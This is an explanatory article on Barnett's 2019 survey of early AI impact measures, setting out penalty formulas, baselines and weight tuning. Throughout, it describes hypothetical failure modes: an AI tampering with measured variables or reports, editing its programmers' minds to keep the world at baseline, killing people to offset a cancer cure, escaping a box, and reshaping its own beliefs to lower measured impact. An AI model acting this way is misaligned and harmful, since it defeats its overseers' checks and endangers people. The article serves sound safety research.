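# Matthew Barnett's "A Survey of Early Impact Measures" (2019)

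## What the survey covers and what an impact penalty is

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an AI's action or policy changes the world. A policy specifies what the AI would do in each situation it might meet. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, proposed these measures to guard against side effects, which are changes an AI causes that its task did not call for. The designer multiplies the measure by a weight and subtracts the result, called the impact penalty, from the AI's goal. If the measure captures what the designer had in mind, an AI with this penalty should give up a little task performance to leave the rest of the world alone. Much of the literature is about ways the measure might fail to capture what the designer intended.

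"A Survey of Early Impact Measures" is a short review of the first proposals of this kind. Matthew Barnett published it on 6 August 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and on its sister site LessWrong. It belongs to a series of near-daily posts called "Daily Insights", and it was something of a stopgap: Barnett had promised readers an introduction to statistical learning theory, found it harder to write than expected, and turned to impact measures in the meantime. The survey examines four works:

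- "The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed", a 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which suggests comparing worlds on a long list of variables.
- *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), which develops the same idea more formally. The survey gives its date as 2015, the year on the paper's first page.
- The third section of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, which raises the possibility of learning the penalty.
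- "Low impact", a 2016 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the explanatory website Arbital, which lists ways in which a penalty could backfire.

The survey leaves out two newer measures, which Barnett explained the next day in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019). It only points ahead to relative reachability, a measure by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that averages how much harder the AI has made it to reach each possible state of the world. It doesn't explain attainable utility preservation (AUP), Alexander Turner's penalty on changes in how well the AI could pursue a set of other goals. In the sequel, Barnett also concedes that he found only four papers for the survey, which he had meant to be fairly comprehensive, because very little published work built on Armstrong's first post in the five years after it. A reader who stops at the survey therefore misses the measures that were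 drawing the most attention at the time. The brief paragraph on impact in Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* was entirely about the newer work: relative reachability, AUP, and a definition of impact as change in our ability to get what we want.

### Penalising change instead of listing harms

The four works share a starting point, which Armstrong and Levinstein explain with three modest-sounding goals: make paperclips, filter the spam in an account, and cure a person's cancer. A weak AI would pursue these roughly as intended. A very powerful one could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or end the cancer by killing the patient, and each action would satisfy its goal as written. Safety clauses could forbid the AI to kill anyone or cause deaths inadvertently, but a more powerful AI has more ways to do harm, so the list would have to grow to cover imprisonment, lost happiness,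 lost free will and whatever else its author can foresee. Instead of listing harms, Armstrong and Levinstein try to define a small effect on the world in general. They hope that an AI limited to small effects would make a few more paperclips and do little else, even if nobody had told it which disasters to avoid.

Their general form is

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ is a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they achieve the task, such as making paperclips or catching spam. $R$ is the penalty function, which grows with the AI's impact. The penalty weight $\mu$ sets how much impact counts relative to the task. The AI tries to maximize the difference, $U$.

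The penalty can restrain the AI only if $u$ is bounded. If $u$ counted paperclips, a large enough number of them would outweigh any penalty for seizing a country's steel, and the AI would seize it. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore cap $u$. Suppose $u$ runs from 0 to 1, and an idle AI scores 0 on both the task and the penalty. Any plan with an impact above $1/\mu$ then has a negative total, so it is worse than idleness whatever it achieves. They also ask that a score near the cap be fairly easy to reach. Otherwise only drastic plans would score well, the penalty would rule those out, and the AI would do nothing.

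They put no bound on $R$, so that more impact always means a larger penalty. However, the first measure they propose is a difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1. If $\mu$ were 0.5, even the most drastic plan would lose at most half a point, and it would still score higher than doing nothing if it completed the task. The protection therefore depends on the size of $\mu$ as much as on the ceiling on $u$.

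Armstrong and Levinstein mostly take for granted that change itself is a good stand-in for harm, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give a reason in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They split what a designer wants into a part about the task and a part about everything else. The task part is comparatively easy to write down because the designer has thought about the task the system was built for. The other part has to cover anything that could go wrong anywhere. But people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so "leave it as it is" is a reasonable first guess at what they want from the rest of the world. Lindner and colleagues call this a coarse approximation and point out that plenty of change is neutral or even welcome.

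### Three choices in every proposal

The formula leaves $R$ open. Lindner and colleagues give a version for reinforcement learning, where an AI learns from a numerical reward at each step, and most later proposals fit it. With $\mu$ for the weight, the AI's reward at time $t$ is

$$r(s_t) - \mu \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the actual state of the world, $r$ is the reward that the designer specified, $b_t$ is the state chosen for comparison, and $d$ is a rule for how far apart the two states lie. A designer thus has three things to settle: the baseline $b_t$, the deviation measure $d$ and the penalty weight $\mu$.

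Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from the far side of a room, and a child comes in and scatters toys on the floor. If the baseline is the room as it was at the start, the toys move the room away from the baseline, so the penalty gives the robot a reason to stop the child. If the baseline is the room as it would have been without the robot, it includes the toys, so the robot gains nothing by interfering.

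Armstrong and Levinstein choose a baseline of the second sort, a world in which the AI never came on. To make it well defined, they have the AI start only if a signal passes through a wire, which runs through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Both outcomes then have a probability above zero, so the AI can compare its forecasts for the world where the signal got through and the world where it did not. Later authors mostly use a baseline in which the AI is present but takes the null action, meaning it does nothing. Lindner and colleagues note that the two baselines can differ, because the mere presence of an AI may change how others behave. They add that doing nothing is not always safe. An AI that does nothing while driving a car on a motorway will probably crash, so inaction is a poor standard of harmlessness in that case.

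The deviation measure defines how far a state is from the baseline. The crudest one for the robot would count the objects that had changed in any way. A moved cup and a smashed vase would then count equally, even though anyone can put the cup back. Much of the later work on deviation measures is about distinguishing such cases.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for fetching the cup by the direct path and 9 for taking a detour around the vase, and its penalty is the crude count multiplied by the weight $\mu$. The direct path scores $10 - 2\mu$, since both the cup and the vase have changed. The detour scores $9 - \mu$, and standing still scores 0. If $\mu$ is below 1, the robot takes the direct path and breaks the vase. If $\mu$ is above 9, it stands still. It takes the detour, as its owner wants, only when $\mu$ is between those limits. The formula doesn't specify the limits, though they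 can be worked out for a toy room. For a powerful AI in the actual world, someone would have to find them another way, and testing values that are too low could be dangerous.

### What such a measure could be for

The survey only briefly describes the purpose of an impact penalty, which is to avoid catastrophes by avoiding large side effects altogether. Barnett discussed this purpose in a separate post on 8 August, his third in three days, and suggested four uses.

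One use of an impact penalty is as a regulariser, a term that machine learning engineers add to a training objective to keep a model from fitting limited data too closely. Barnett imagined an AI that learns what humans value and then acts on it. Early on it has little evidence about those values, so a strong penalty confines it to chores like laundry and dishes. The penalty weakens as the evidence accumulates, and eventually the AI might run a company. Barnett was not optimistic about learning human values on that scale, but thought that narrower versions of the project could still use the penalty.

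The second use is as a precaution during training. Training is a search through many possible models, and it might turn up one that pursues a different goal from the one the trainers meant. A penalty would keep such a model from doing anything drastic while its trainers were still testing it, and they could drop the penalty before release. But the trainers would need enough control over the model's internals to attach the penalty to the goal it actually pursues, and Barnett admitted he found it hard to picture how they could do this.

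A penalty could also permanently limit an AI built for one task or for answering questions. Barnett worried that an AI held to small effects in this way may lose out to rivals with no such limit.

The last use doesn't require a working penalty. Barnett thought that research on impact could clarify a muddled concept. His example was that "impact" can mean that the world now looks very different, or that someone can now achieve much more or much less than before. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes events that drastically curtail humanity's potential, which fits the second meaning better.

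The four uses overlap, and Shah did not see how the first differed from the second and third. Barnett answered that a regulariser fades as the AI learns, while a limit stays until the AI is retired, but added that the post had come out of a brainstorming session and no longer reflected Barnett's thinking on impact measures. Asya Bergal, who summarised the post for Shah's newsletter, liked the first two uses best and found the conceptual one unconvincing. Turner, one of the field's main developers, later called the conceptual use the most exciting of the four.

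### Whether the subject deserved study

Barnett wrote the survey during a debate about whether impact measures were worth researching. Earlier in 2019, Oliver Habryka had recommended that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, give Turner \$30,000, while stating in the same write-up that work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment. Habryka admired how Turner worked and relied on the judgment of other researchers who liked the direction. Turner responded by opening a LessWrong thread to collect reasons for such pessimism. He noted that a pessimist could think either that nobody will find a good measure or that a good measure would not help much.

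The LessWrong user Vaniver gave an argument that applies to both. Splitting a hard problem in two helps only if the halves can be solved separately, and Vaniver doubted that impact can be separated from the rest of alignment. Someone who had already solved alignment would probably use an impact measure to put the solution into practice, but solving impact first brings the rest no closer. When another commenter asked why getting the penalty right would not be enough, Vaniver replied that an AI whose goal wildly overvalues some outcome will accept even a correctly measured penalty to achieve it. Armstrong and Levinstein's ceiling on $u$ partly answers this, since it limits how much the AI can gain, but it does not address the broader doubt about whether impact can be solved separately.

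Daniel Filan made that doubt more concrete by noting that any computer doing something important gives off heat and shifts the weather, and in time changes who meets whom and which children are born. To tell these changes from the ones that matter, a measure would need to describe the world much as humans do when they judge it. Filan suspected that this takes as much human input as teaching an AI human values directly, in which case one could do that and skip the penalty, though Filan called this more an impression than a belief. Krakovna shared the worry about irrelevant changes but argued that a measure may draw on human values as long as building it is easier than learning those values in general. She pointed to a method that infers what people care about from the state in which they have left their surroundings. Most of the disagreement about tractability is over whether a measure can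 be built more easily than human values can be learned.

Paul Christiano's objection, which Turner quoted in the thread, would apply even if impact could be measured perfectly. Christiano expected that if AI goes badly, it will do so over months or years, as people lose control of a world that AI systems are changing faster and faster. A penalty on large effects would do little to prevent this, because nobody in that scenario asked for a small effect and got a large one.

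In the third post, Barnett replied that critics often fault impact measures for failing at something they were never meant to do, and that nobody offered them as a complete solution to alignment. This adequately answers the complaint that a penalty would not teach an AI what humans value. It is a weaker answer to Vaniver and Filan, who doubted that one could build even the limited tool without first solving the larger problem, and it does not address Christiano's forecast. In the same post, Barnett declined to endorse impact measures as an especially tractable or important area of research, and in the sequel attributed interest in them mainly to the intuitive arguments for each approach rather than to any experiment.

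## Measuring impact as a difference between worlds

Filan and Vaniver doubted that anyone could define impact separately from human values. Stuart Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), the oldest of the four works, attempts to do so. Someone playing against the chess computer Deep Blue can't foresee the moves but knows who will win. Armstrong thought a superintelligent AI would make the whole world predictable in the same way. If it wanted to cover the universe with smiley faces, its goal would be the most important fact anyone could know, and the name of the next American president would hardly matter. Conversely, he reasoned, if an AI has a low impact, its goal should be a fairly unimportant fact, and the world should look much as it would have without the AI.

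Armstrong makes "without the AI" definite by using an early form of the wire from his later paper with Levinstein, but with two AIs. The first, the master, can only write the source code of the second, the disciple, which then acts in the world. The code is sent along the wire, where a random event, $X$, determines whether it gets through. If $X = 1$, the code arrives unchanged. If $X = 0$, the event erases the code and the disciple never exists.

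In Armstrong's example, the master wants up to a thousand paperclips, and the disciple will make them in an open factory with no other precautions. For each program $S$ it might write, the master uses its evidence $e$ to forecast two probability distributions over future worlds, $P(e,S,1)$ supposing that $X = 1$ and $P(e,S,0)$ supposing that $X = 0$. The penalty grows with the difference between them. Armstrong set aside the social effects of the experiment, such as people's reactions to a low-impact AI that worked, but admitted that it was unclear how to exclude them.

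### Grouping worlds together

An obvious way to compare the forecasts, adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each possible world, produces practically the same penalty for every program, so the penalty can't affect which program the master writes. A complete description of a world includes whether the disciple is in it, and the disciple almost certainly exists when $X = 1$ and almost certainly doesn't when $X = 0$. The two distributions therefore have practically no world in common, and the differences add up to about 2, the largest possible total, whatever the disciple does.

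Armstrong's remedy is coarse-graining, which groups together worlds with very similar values for a chosen set of variables, whether or not the worlds contain the disciple. Under the heading "twenty (million) questions", he suggests using a huge number of variables, such as the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. The master then compares $P(e,S,1)(W)$ with $P(e,S,0)(W)$ for each group $W$.

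Suppose the list had only one entry, pesticide use, with the values light, moderate and heavy. Without the disciple, their probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A disciple that stays in its factory doesn't change them, so its impact is 0. A disciple that seizes the world's farmland for factories might change them to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The differences are 0.68, 0.49 and 0.19, which add up to an impact of 1.36.

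Barnett's survey describes a different measure from Armstrong's. In the survey's version, people choose a list of variables, and the penalty is the distance between the values of those variables after a proposed action and their values after the null action. Armstrong compares the probabilities of groups of worlds, and his baseline is a world in which nobody created the disciple.

The first discrepancy matters whenever chance is involved. Suppose a variable behaves like a fair coin, and the disciple's presence causes the coin to be tossed again. The probability of heads is one half in both forecasts, so Armstrong's measure gives 0. But the two tosses disagree half the time, so the expected distance between the values is well above 0. Armstrong used the example of a hurricane to warn against this mistake. If the master knows that the disciple will somehow move a hurricane, but not where, a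 direct estimate of the difference between the two worlds is large. He therefore has the master estimate each probability separately and only then subtract. Barnett's reading is still a natural one. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) also restates the method as a distance between lists of values, and its example, the expected largest gap, gives the same wrong answer for the coin.

The baseline matters because people may react to the mere presence of an AI. Armstrong's scheme counts their reactions as impact, while a null-action baseline does not. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline also counts them, and they suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is active and only its decisions make a difference.

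### Four measures from Armstrong and Levinstein

Armstrong and Levinstein replace the master and the disciple with a single AI. $X$ is the event that the AI turns on, and $\neg X$ is the event that it stays off. They offer four ways to compare the two.

**The largest change in probability.** The first measure is a version of twenty million questions, now twenty billion. $V_w$ stands for the values that all the variables take in world $w$, and the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any such combination:

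$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|$$

The variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the nighttime brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list can't include the AI's own electricity use, which would directly reveal whether the AI was on, but it could include a whole county's. Nobody has to measure the variables, since the AI only estimates them, and the definitions can be rough. For example, the Shanghai closing numbers could be defined as the signal on a certain wire, which would carry noise in a world without a stock exchange.

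Taking the maximum creates a problem that gets worse as the list of variables grows. Suppose thirty variables behave like fair coins, which gives about a billion equally likely combinations, and a thirty-first records whether humans exist. If the AI killed everyone and left the coins alone, each combination with humans would fall in probability from one billionth to zero, and each one without them would rise from zero to one billionth. The penalty for human extinction, which is the largest of these changes, would be one billionth. Adding up the changes, as in the 2012 scheme, would give 2. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that "softer" versions of the maximum might work, and the formula needs one to avoid this problem.

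**The importance of knowing X.** If an AI has a low impact, the news that it came on should tell people little about anything they care about. Armstrong had wanted to measure the importance of such news in 2012 but had no clear way to do it. The paper's answer is to use a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions and ask how much the news changes the expected score on any of them:

$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\, \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{F}} |\mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S} \cup X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S} \cup \neg X)|$$

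$\mathcal{F}$ is a large collection of facts that could hold whether or not the AI was turned on, and $\mathcal{S}$ is any selection from it. These selections reveal effects that would otherwise cancel out. If the AI's work helps farmers in wet years and ruins them in dry ones, their expected income might not change overall, but it changes once $\mathcal{S}$ includes the fact that the year is dry. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could choose a class of utility functions likely to contain the ones that humans have or might have. They would add other functions as a safeguard and exclude any that depend directly on $X$. The functions would also need a common scale, because otherwise the one with the largest values would determine the maximum. Of the four measures, this one is closest to the later idea of AUP.

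**Undetectability.** If a person lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, so that nobody today can tell whether they existed, they probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same test to an AI. They imagine an ideal reasoner who examines a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on, and tries to work out whether the AI came on. With all the data, such a reasoner might always succeed, so they measure how much of it the reasoner would need:

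$$R = \min_\rho \left\{ \mathbb{E}'\!\left(\frac{P(g^\rho \mid X,b)}{P(g^\rho \mid \neg X,b)}\right) > 10 \ \text{ or } \ \mathbb{E}'\!\left(\frac{P(g^\rho \mid \neg X,b)}{P(g^\rho \mid X,b)}\right) > 10 \right\}$$

Here $b$ is background information, $g^\rho$ is a random sample containing a share $\rho$ of the data, and $P$ is the ideal reasoner's probability. $\mathbb{E}'$ is the AI's estimate of what that reasoner would find. $R$ is the smallest share of the data at which the AI expects one hypothesis to make the evidence more than ten times as likely as the other does.

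As printed, this formula gives a larger penalty to an AI that has less impact. An AI that rebuilt the planet would leave traces everywhere, and a thousandth of the data might be enough to expose it, so $R$ would be 0.001. For a discreet AI, $R$ might be 0.9. Since the AI's total is $u - \mu R$, the destructive AI would lose only $0.001\mu$, while the discreet one would lose $0.9\mu$. The formula has to be inverted before use, for instance by replacing $R$ with $1 - R$. The destructive AI would then lose $0.999\mu$ and the discreet one $0.1\mu$.

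**The shape of the future.** The fourth approach would compare the probability distributions over futures with and without the AI, using general features such as their means, variances and peaks instead of a list of variables. Without a powerful AI, probability is spread widely over possible futures, but an AI that forces the world towards its goal concentrates probability on a few outcomes.

The standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, fails here. It is

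$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_w Q(w) \log \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

and it becomes infinite if any world is possible under $Q$ but impossible under $P$. Every world in which the AI stayed off is possible given $\neg X$ and impossible given $X$, so the divergence is infinite for every AI, however harmless. This is the same lack of overlap that prevented Armstrong from comparing single worlds. The paper suggests a bounded alternative from a family called Bregman divergences and leaves open whether one would work. The sum of squared differences belongs to that family. When two distributions have no world in common, it reduces to the sum of all the squared probabilities, which stays finite and grows as either future becomes more concentrated.

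But concentration is only a rough sign of harm. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI could remake the world for its goal while still producing a distribution with the right formal features. Barnett adds that a good enough forecaster would put nearly all its probability on one future in either case. Both distributions would then be a single spike, so their shapes could not be used to tell them apart.

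### Whether the penalty rewards power

*The mathematics of reduced impact* concedes that an AI could manipulate the measurements. The disciple might take over the cosmos while keeping GDP about where it would have been or, more plausibly, corrupt whatever reports GDP to the master. Armstrong and Levinstein add in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to any values it liked, so the penalty has to deter it before it gains that much control. Their main defence is to measure more variables, since a takeover would have to leave all of them undisturbed.

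Yudkowsky raised a different problem in the comments in 2012, although the survey presents the two as a single flaw. His objection holds even if the list is complete and nobody can tamper with it. Small disturbances from the AI's work spread through the weather and everything that depends on it, changing the listed variables. To reduce its penalty, the AI has to reverse those changes. Yudkowsky predicted that it would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to do this, and concluded that a huge penalty over the whole world would produce something that would "exert lots and lots of power". Lengthening the list helps with Armstrong's problem by making the measurements harder to game, but worsens Yudkowsky's by giving the AI more to control.

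Another commenter replied that, with a cap on the task's value, the AI will prefer to do nothing as long as the penalty for large-scale nanotechnology reliably exceeds that value. Armstrong gave a similar answer and added two safeguards. The penalty would depend on the largest deviation at any moment, so the AI could not escape it by seizing the world and then reversing the changes. The list would also consist of variables that are unpredictable after small disturbances but fairly predictable after large ones. Armstrong called this "a tall order" and accepted that it would not stop some kinds of "miracle science". These replies succeed only if the machinery for correcting the world itself disturbs something on the list, since otherwise the AI can build it without penalty.

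In the 2016 Arbital article, Yudkowsky calls the general problem a stasis incentive, a reason for the AI to hold the world at the baseline. The AI might edit its programmers' minds so that they do what they would have done had it taken the null action. It might spread across the galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to its expected state. In a less exotic example from Barnett's survey, researchers build a low-impact AI to learn about alignment. The AI would have an incentive to minimize what they learn, because every new insight would be a departure from the world without the AI.

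Barnett accepts that the error is important but finds Yudkowsky's conclusion about power "a bit silly". Barnett argues that a measure that gives an AI a reason to seize power "doesn't really sound like an impact measure at all". This is a reasonable view of what the word should mean. Most people would say that an AI running the world's weather had a large impact, even if the weather came out as it would have anyway. But Yudkowsky was objecting to a formula that has no term for the effort of keeping the variables in place. If the AI controls the weather perfectly and its equipment affects nothing on the list, its penalty is 0. Barnett gives a test that a good measure should pass but doesn't supply a measure that passes it.

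The survey suggests where to look for a better concept of impact. Barnett thinks that people judge impact by its effect on what someone can do. Becoming president is a big event because the office brings power, such as command of the military, and a nuclear war is one because it leaves the survivors with few options. Barnett also doubts that humans make the mistake Yudkowsky describes, which is some evidence that a better concept exists.

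### Undoing the task

Even when the AI doesn't try to control the rest of the world, it may have a reason to undo the effects of its own work, which is called offsetting. In the Arbital article's example, an AI cures cancer, so the death rate falls below the baseline, and the AI can bring it back up by killing other people. Similarly, an AI that had to paint every car pink might obscure people's vision so that nobody noticed.

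Yudkowsky points out that exempting the consequences of the finished task from the penalty would exempt too much. If the AI painted the cars with self-replicating pink nanomachines, their spread would also be a consequence of the paint job. People want to allow the surprise of the cars' owners and forbid the replication simply because one is fine and the other is terrible. A designer who builds that judgement into the measure has to specify what is good and bad, which the impact penalty was supposed to avoid.

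Armstrong and Levinstein partly answer this by comparing the AI's success with the same success reached by luck. Suppose the AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and if it is off, a random device picks instead. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announced success. The owners are equally pleased in both, so the AI gains nothing by spoiling its own tip, while any other disturbance still counts. The method requires a reasonable chance that the result would have happened without the AI. A chance of one in a thousand may be enough for a stock tip, but nobody would find a cure for cancer by picking at random.

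### Chaos and predictable effects

The weather causes a second problem besides the AI's incentive to control it. According to the Arbital article, any action will eventually change the position of every air molecule on Earth. If a measure counts such changes, it is close to its maximum before the AI does anything deliberate. The AI could then deliberately cause a hurricane or strike a target with lightning, and its measured impact would barely increase.

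Armstrong and Levinstein count only the differences that someone could predict in advance. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and therefore votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but many other small things could have swung the election, and nobody could have predicted which candidate the apricots would help. The probability of Alice's victory was the same with either breakfast, so the penalty is 0. Deliberately causing a hurricane would change the predicted probabilities, so it would incur a penalty. Their second measure partly loses this advantage because it takes the maximum over selections of facts. If the facts described the voter's mind closely enough, the effect of the apricots would become predictable and would count.

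Commenters had already argued over this in 2012. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that answers a mathematical question with "yes". The answer makes the user sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida, so the AI breaks out of its box to destroy Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. The commenter who had defended idleness replied that the AI could not have known about the hurricane. Whether a hurricane forms is a little like whether a million coin tosses give an odd number of heads. Turning over one coin always changes the result, but the odds stay even for anyone who doesn't know how the other coins fell.

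That solves the problem of the sneeze, but not of effects that an AI could foresee. The LessWrong user wedrifid described a question whose answer proves a theorem that leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy, all of which a clever AI might predict. Yudkowsky agreed that one such case was enough, and suggested another in which the answer predictably causes a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI then goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

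The Arbital article questions this principle because counting only foreseeable effects seems to confuse the world with someone's knowledge of it. Yudkowsky asks whether an AI could then release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Armstrong's measure can handle that case if the list includes the total number of deaths, which would rise predictably whoever the victims were. The penalty's dependence on the AI's knowledge is harder to remove. A weak AI foresees few consequences, so it may behave well in training, but the same penalty may have a quite different effect once the AI can trace thousands of them. Naiff and Goel agree that only predictable impact should count, but they note that this also gives the AI a reason to alter its own model of the world until it believes its impact is low.

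### Who chooses the variables

Some large, predictable effects don't matter to anyone. Naiff and Goel report an example, which they credit to a later post by Armstrong. An AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that within a billion years this will shift the planets' orbits by an amount it can estimate. Killing every human would displace very little mass by comparison. If a designer tried to avoid questions of value by measuring impact on a list of large physical objects, such as mountains, planets and galaxies, the AI would give the orbits more weight than humanity. Counting only predictable effects would not help, because the AI can predict this one.

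The original lists avoid this result because most of their variables were chosen with human life in mind. GDP and sewage matter to people, and even the price of a circus ticket depends on a circus and people to visit it. The example therefore supports Filan's suspicion that a measure has to describe the world much as humans do.

The designer may not need a complete account of human values. Naiff and Goel think that learning what counts as a large impact should be easier, partly because people agree about it more. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a momentous act but disagreed about whether it was good. Where people disagree about the size of an impact, the designer can use the highest estimate. The list can also include things that few people value for their own sake, such as the Moon, whose disappearance would disrupt so much else that it would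 be a useful warning sign. Overestimating an impact also does fairly little harm, since the AI merely does less than it could.

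## Setting the penalty's strength, or learning the penalty

An AI that does less than it could may be safe but useless, and its owners will then want to lower the penalty weight $\mu$ until it does something useful. In ordinary machine learning, engineers routinely train a model several times with different weights on the regulariser, test each version on held-out data, and keep the weight that gives the best predictions. A bad setting only leads to a poor test result. Barnett points out that this trial and error would be dangerous with a powerful AI, because trying a small $\mu$ means running an AI that is barely restrained.

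Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with $\mu$ so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it gradually until the AI takes an action that increases $u$. This doesn't seem especially safe to them either, because without knowing the right value of $\mu$, nobody knows how large the steps should be. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step could skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues similarly object that when researchers tune these penalties in practice with steps of a fixed size, the AI might always go directly from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

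### Linear measures and sudden jumps

Barnett was concerned about measures that increase sharply at some point, and proposed excluding them by testing whether impact grows roughly linearly with what the AI does. If making one paperclip has an impact of $X$ and making two has an impact of $X + Y$, then making three should have an impact of about $X + 2Y$. Barnett thought people could probably run this test before anyone built a superintelligence. If only a superintelligence could compute a measure, that would be a reason to distrust the measure.

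A measure that passes the test can still produce a sudden jump, because the test removes only one cause. Suppose the only options are idleness, a modest plan with $R = 1$, and a drastic plan that completes the task perfectly, with $u = 1$ and $R = 10$. The table gives the total, $u - \mu R$, for the drastic plan and for two versions of the modest one. Idleness always scores 0.

| $\mu$ | Drastic plan ($u = 1$, $R = 10$) | Useful modest plan ($u = 0.5$, $R = 1$) | Feeble modest plan ($u = 0.05$, $R = 1$) |
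|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −5 | −0.1 | −0.55 |
| 0.3 | −2 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

If the useful plan is available, the AI chooses it for any $\mu$ between about 0.056 and 0.5. If the AI has only the feeble and drastic plans, it stays idle until $\mu$ falls below 0.1, then chooses the drastic plan, and it never chooses the feeble one. Each plan's impact is the same in both cases, so the jump from idleness to the drastic plan depends on which plans are available as well as on the measure. As $\mu$ falls, the first plan to beat idleness is the one with the most task value per unit of impact, which is 0.5 for the useful plan, 0.1 for the drastic one and 0.05 for the feeble one.

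Linearity can even make the AI's behavior jump as $\mu$ changes. If each of a thousand paperclips adds 0.001 to $u$ and 1 to $R$, the AI makes none while $\mu$ is above 0.001 and all thousand once $\mu$ falls below it.

In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020), TurnTrout (Alexander Turner) worked out when a designer can rule out a jump to catastrophe. Suppose that $u$ runs from 0 to 1, that every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and that the best reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 more than the worst. If reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, the AI will have chosen a reasonable plan by the time $\mu$ falls to 0.3, and it can't prefer a catastrophe until $\mu$ falls below 0.1. The designer needs only estimates of these quantities, not a list of every plan. The feeble plan fails because it scores too low, even though the drastic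 plan has ten times its impact. This is a good reason for Armstrong and Levinstein's requirement that the AI find it fairly easy to score near the cap.

The gap between 0.3 and 0.1 is a ratio, which affects how the designer should lower $\mu$. In the table, a designer who started at 100 and subtracted 1 each time would go from 1 to 0 and miss the useful plan. One who halved $\mu$ each time would find it, because the largest $\mu$ that produces the plan is nine times the smallest. But the ratio doesn't tell the designer where to start. Turner suggested a $\mu$ so high that even a perfect score on the task would justify no more impact than making one paperclip. Turner also accepted that any estimate of how much worse catastrophes are would be informal.

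A designer could instead set a hard limit on impact and have the AI choose the best plan within it. As the limit rises from zero, a plan with an impact of 1 becomes available before one with an impact of 10, so the AI would choose even the feeble plan before the drastic one. Turner still mostly preferred a penalty, which tends to prevent catastrophes for longer as the designer relaxes it. Either way, someone has to choose a number, which Naiff and Goel regard as an open problem even with a correct measure. They compare the choice to an investor's trade-off between return and risk, and suggest excluding any plan if another offers more value for the same impact. That rule would not exclude the drastic plan in the table, since no other plan achieves as much with an impact of 10.

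### When no setting is safe

Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry is that $\mu$ may have no safe range at all. Once people know that an AI has done something, they will report and comment on it, and the news could influence AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. An AI that foresaw this would assign a large impact to making a single paperclip. In the table, the useful plan's impact would then be close to 10, and the drastic plan would be the first to score higher than doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues expect the same problem wherever small disturbances grow into large ones, and expect it to get worse as AIs become better at predicting consequences.

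They also describe a case where the penalty measures the wrong thing. An AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The reaction with the least waste might produce mostly poison, while another produces more waste, all of it harmless. With a high $\mu$, the AI shuts the plant down, and with a lower one, it runs the poisonous reaction. No value of $\mu$ makes it prefer the harmless waste.

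Since designers can describe the good they want more easily than all the harms they fear, Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to permit the good specifically. One is to exempt the AI's output, a message $O$, from the penalty. If the AI stays off, another device sends a random message, so any message has some chance of appearing without the AI. Their first measure, the largest change in the probability of any combination of variables, then becomes

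$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)|$$

This compares only worlds in which the same message went out. People react to the message in both worlds, so their reactions add nothing to the penalty. If the AI also seized a power station, that would still be penalized. But the exemption does nothing to make the message safe. If the AI sent plans for a medicine that poisoned its users, the poisoning would happen in both worlds and add nothing to the penalty.

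Their other method divides the work between two AIs. Suppose a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a very large effect. So the designers build two AIs, Alice and Bob, and have Alice supply the laser's $x$-coordinate and Bob its $y$-coordinate. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it has no $y$-coordinate, so Alice can give the right $x$-coordinate and still have a low impact. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. In fact both are almost certainly on, and the laser hits the asteroid. Neither can gain by hiding something dangerous in its coordinate or by escaping, since that would have a large impact even if the other AI were off.

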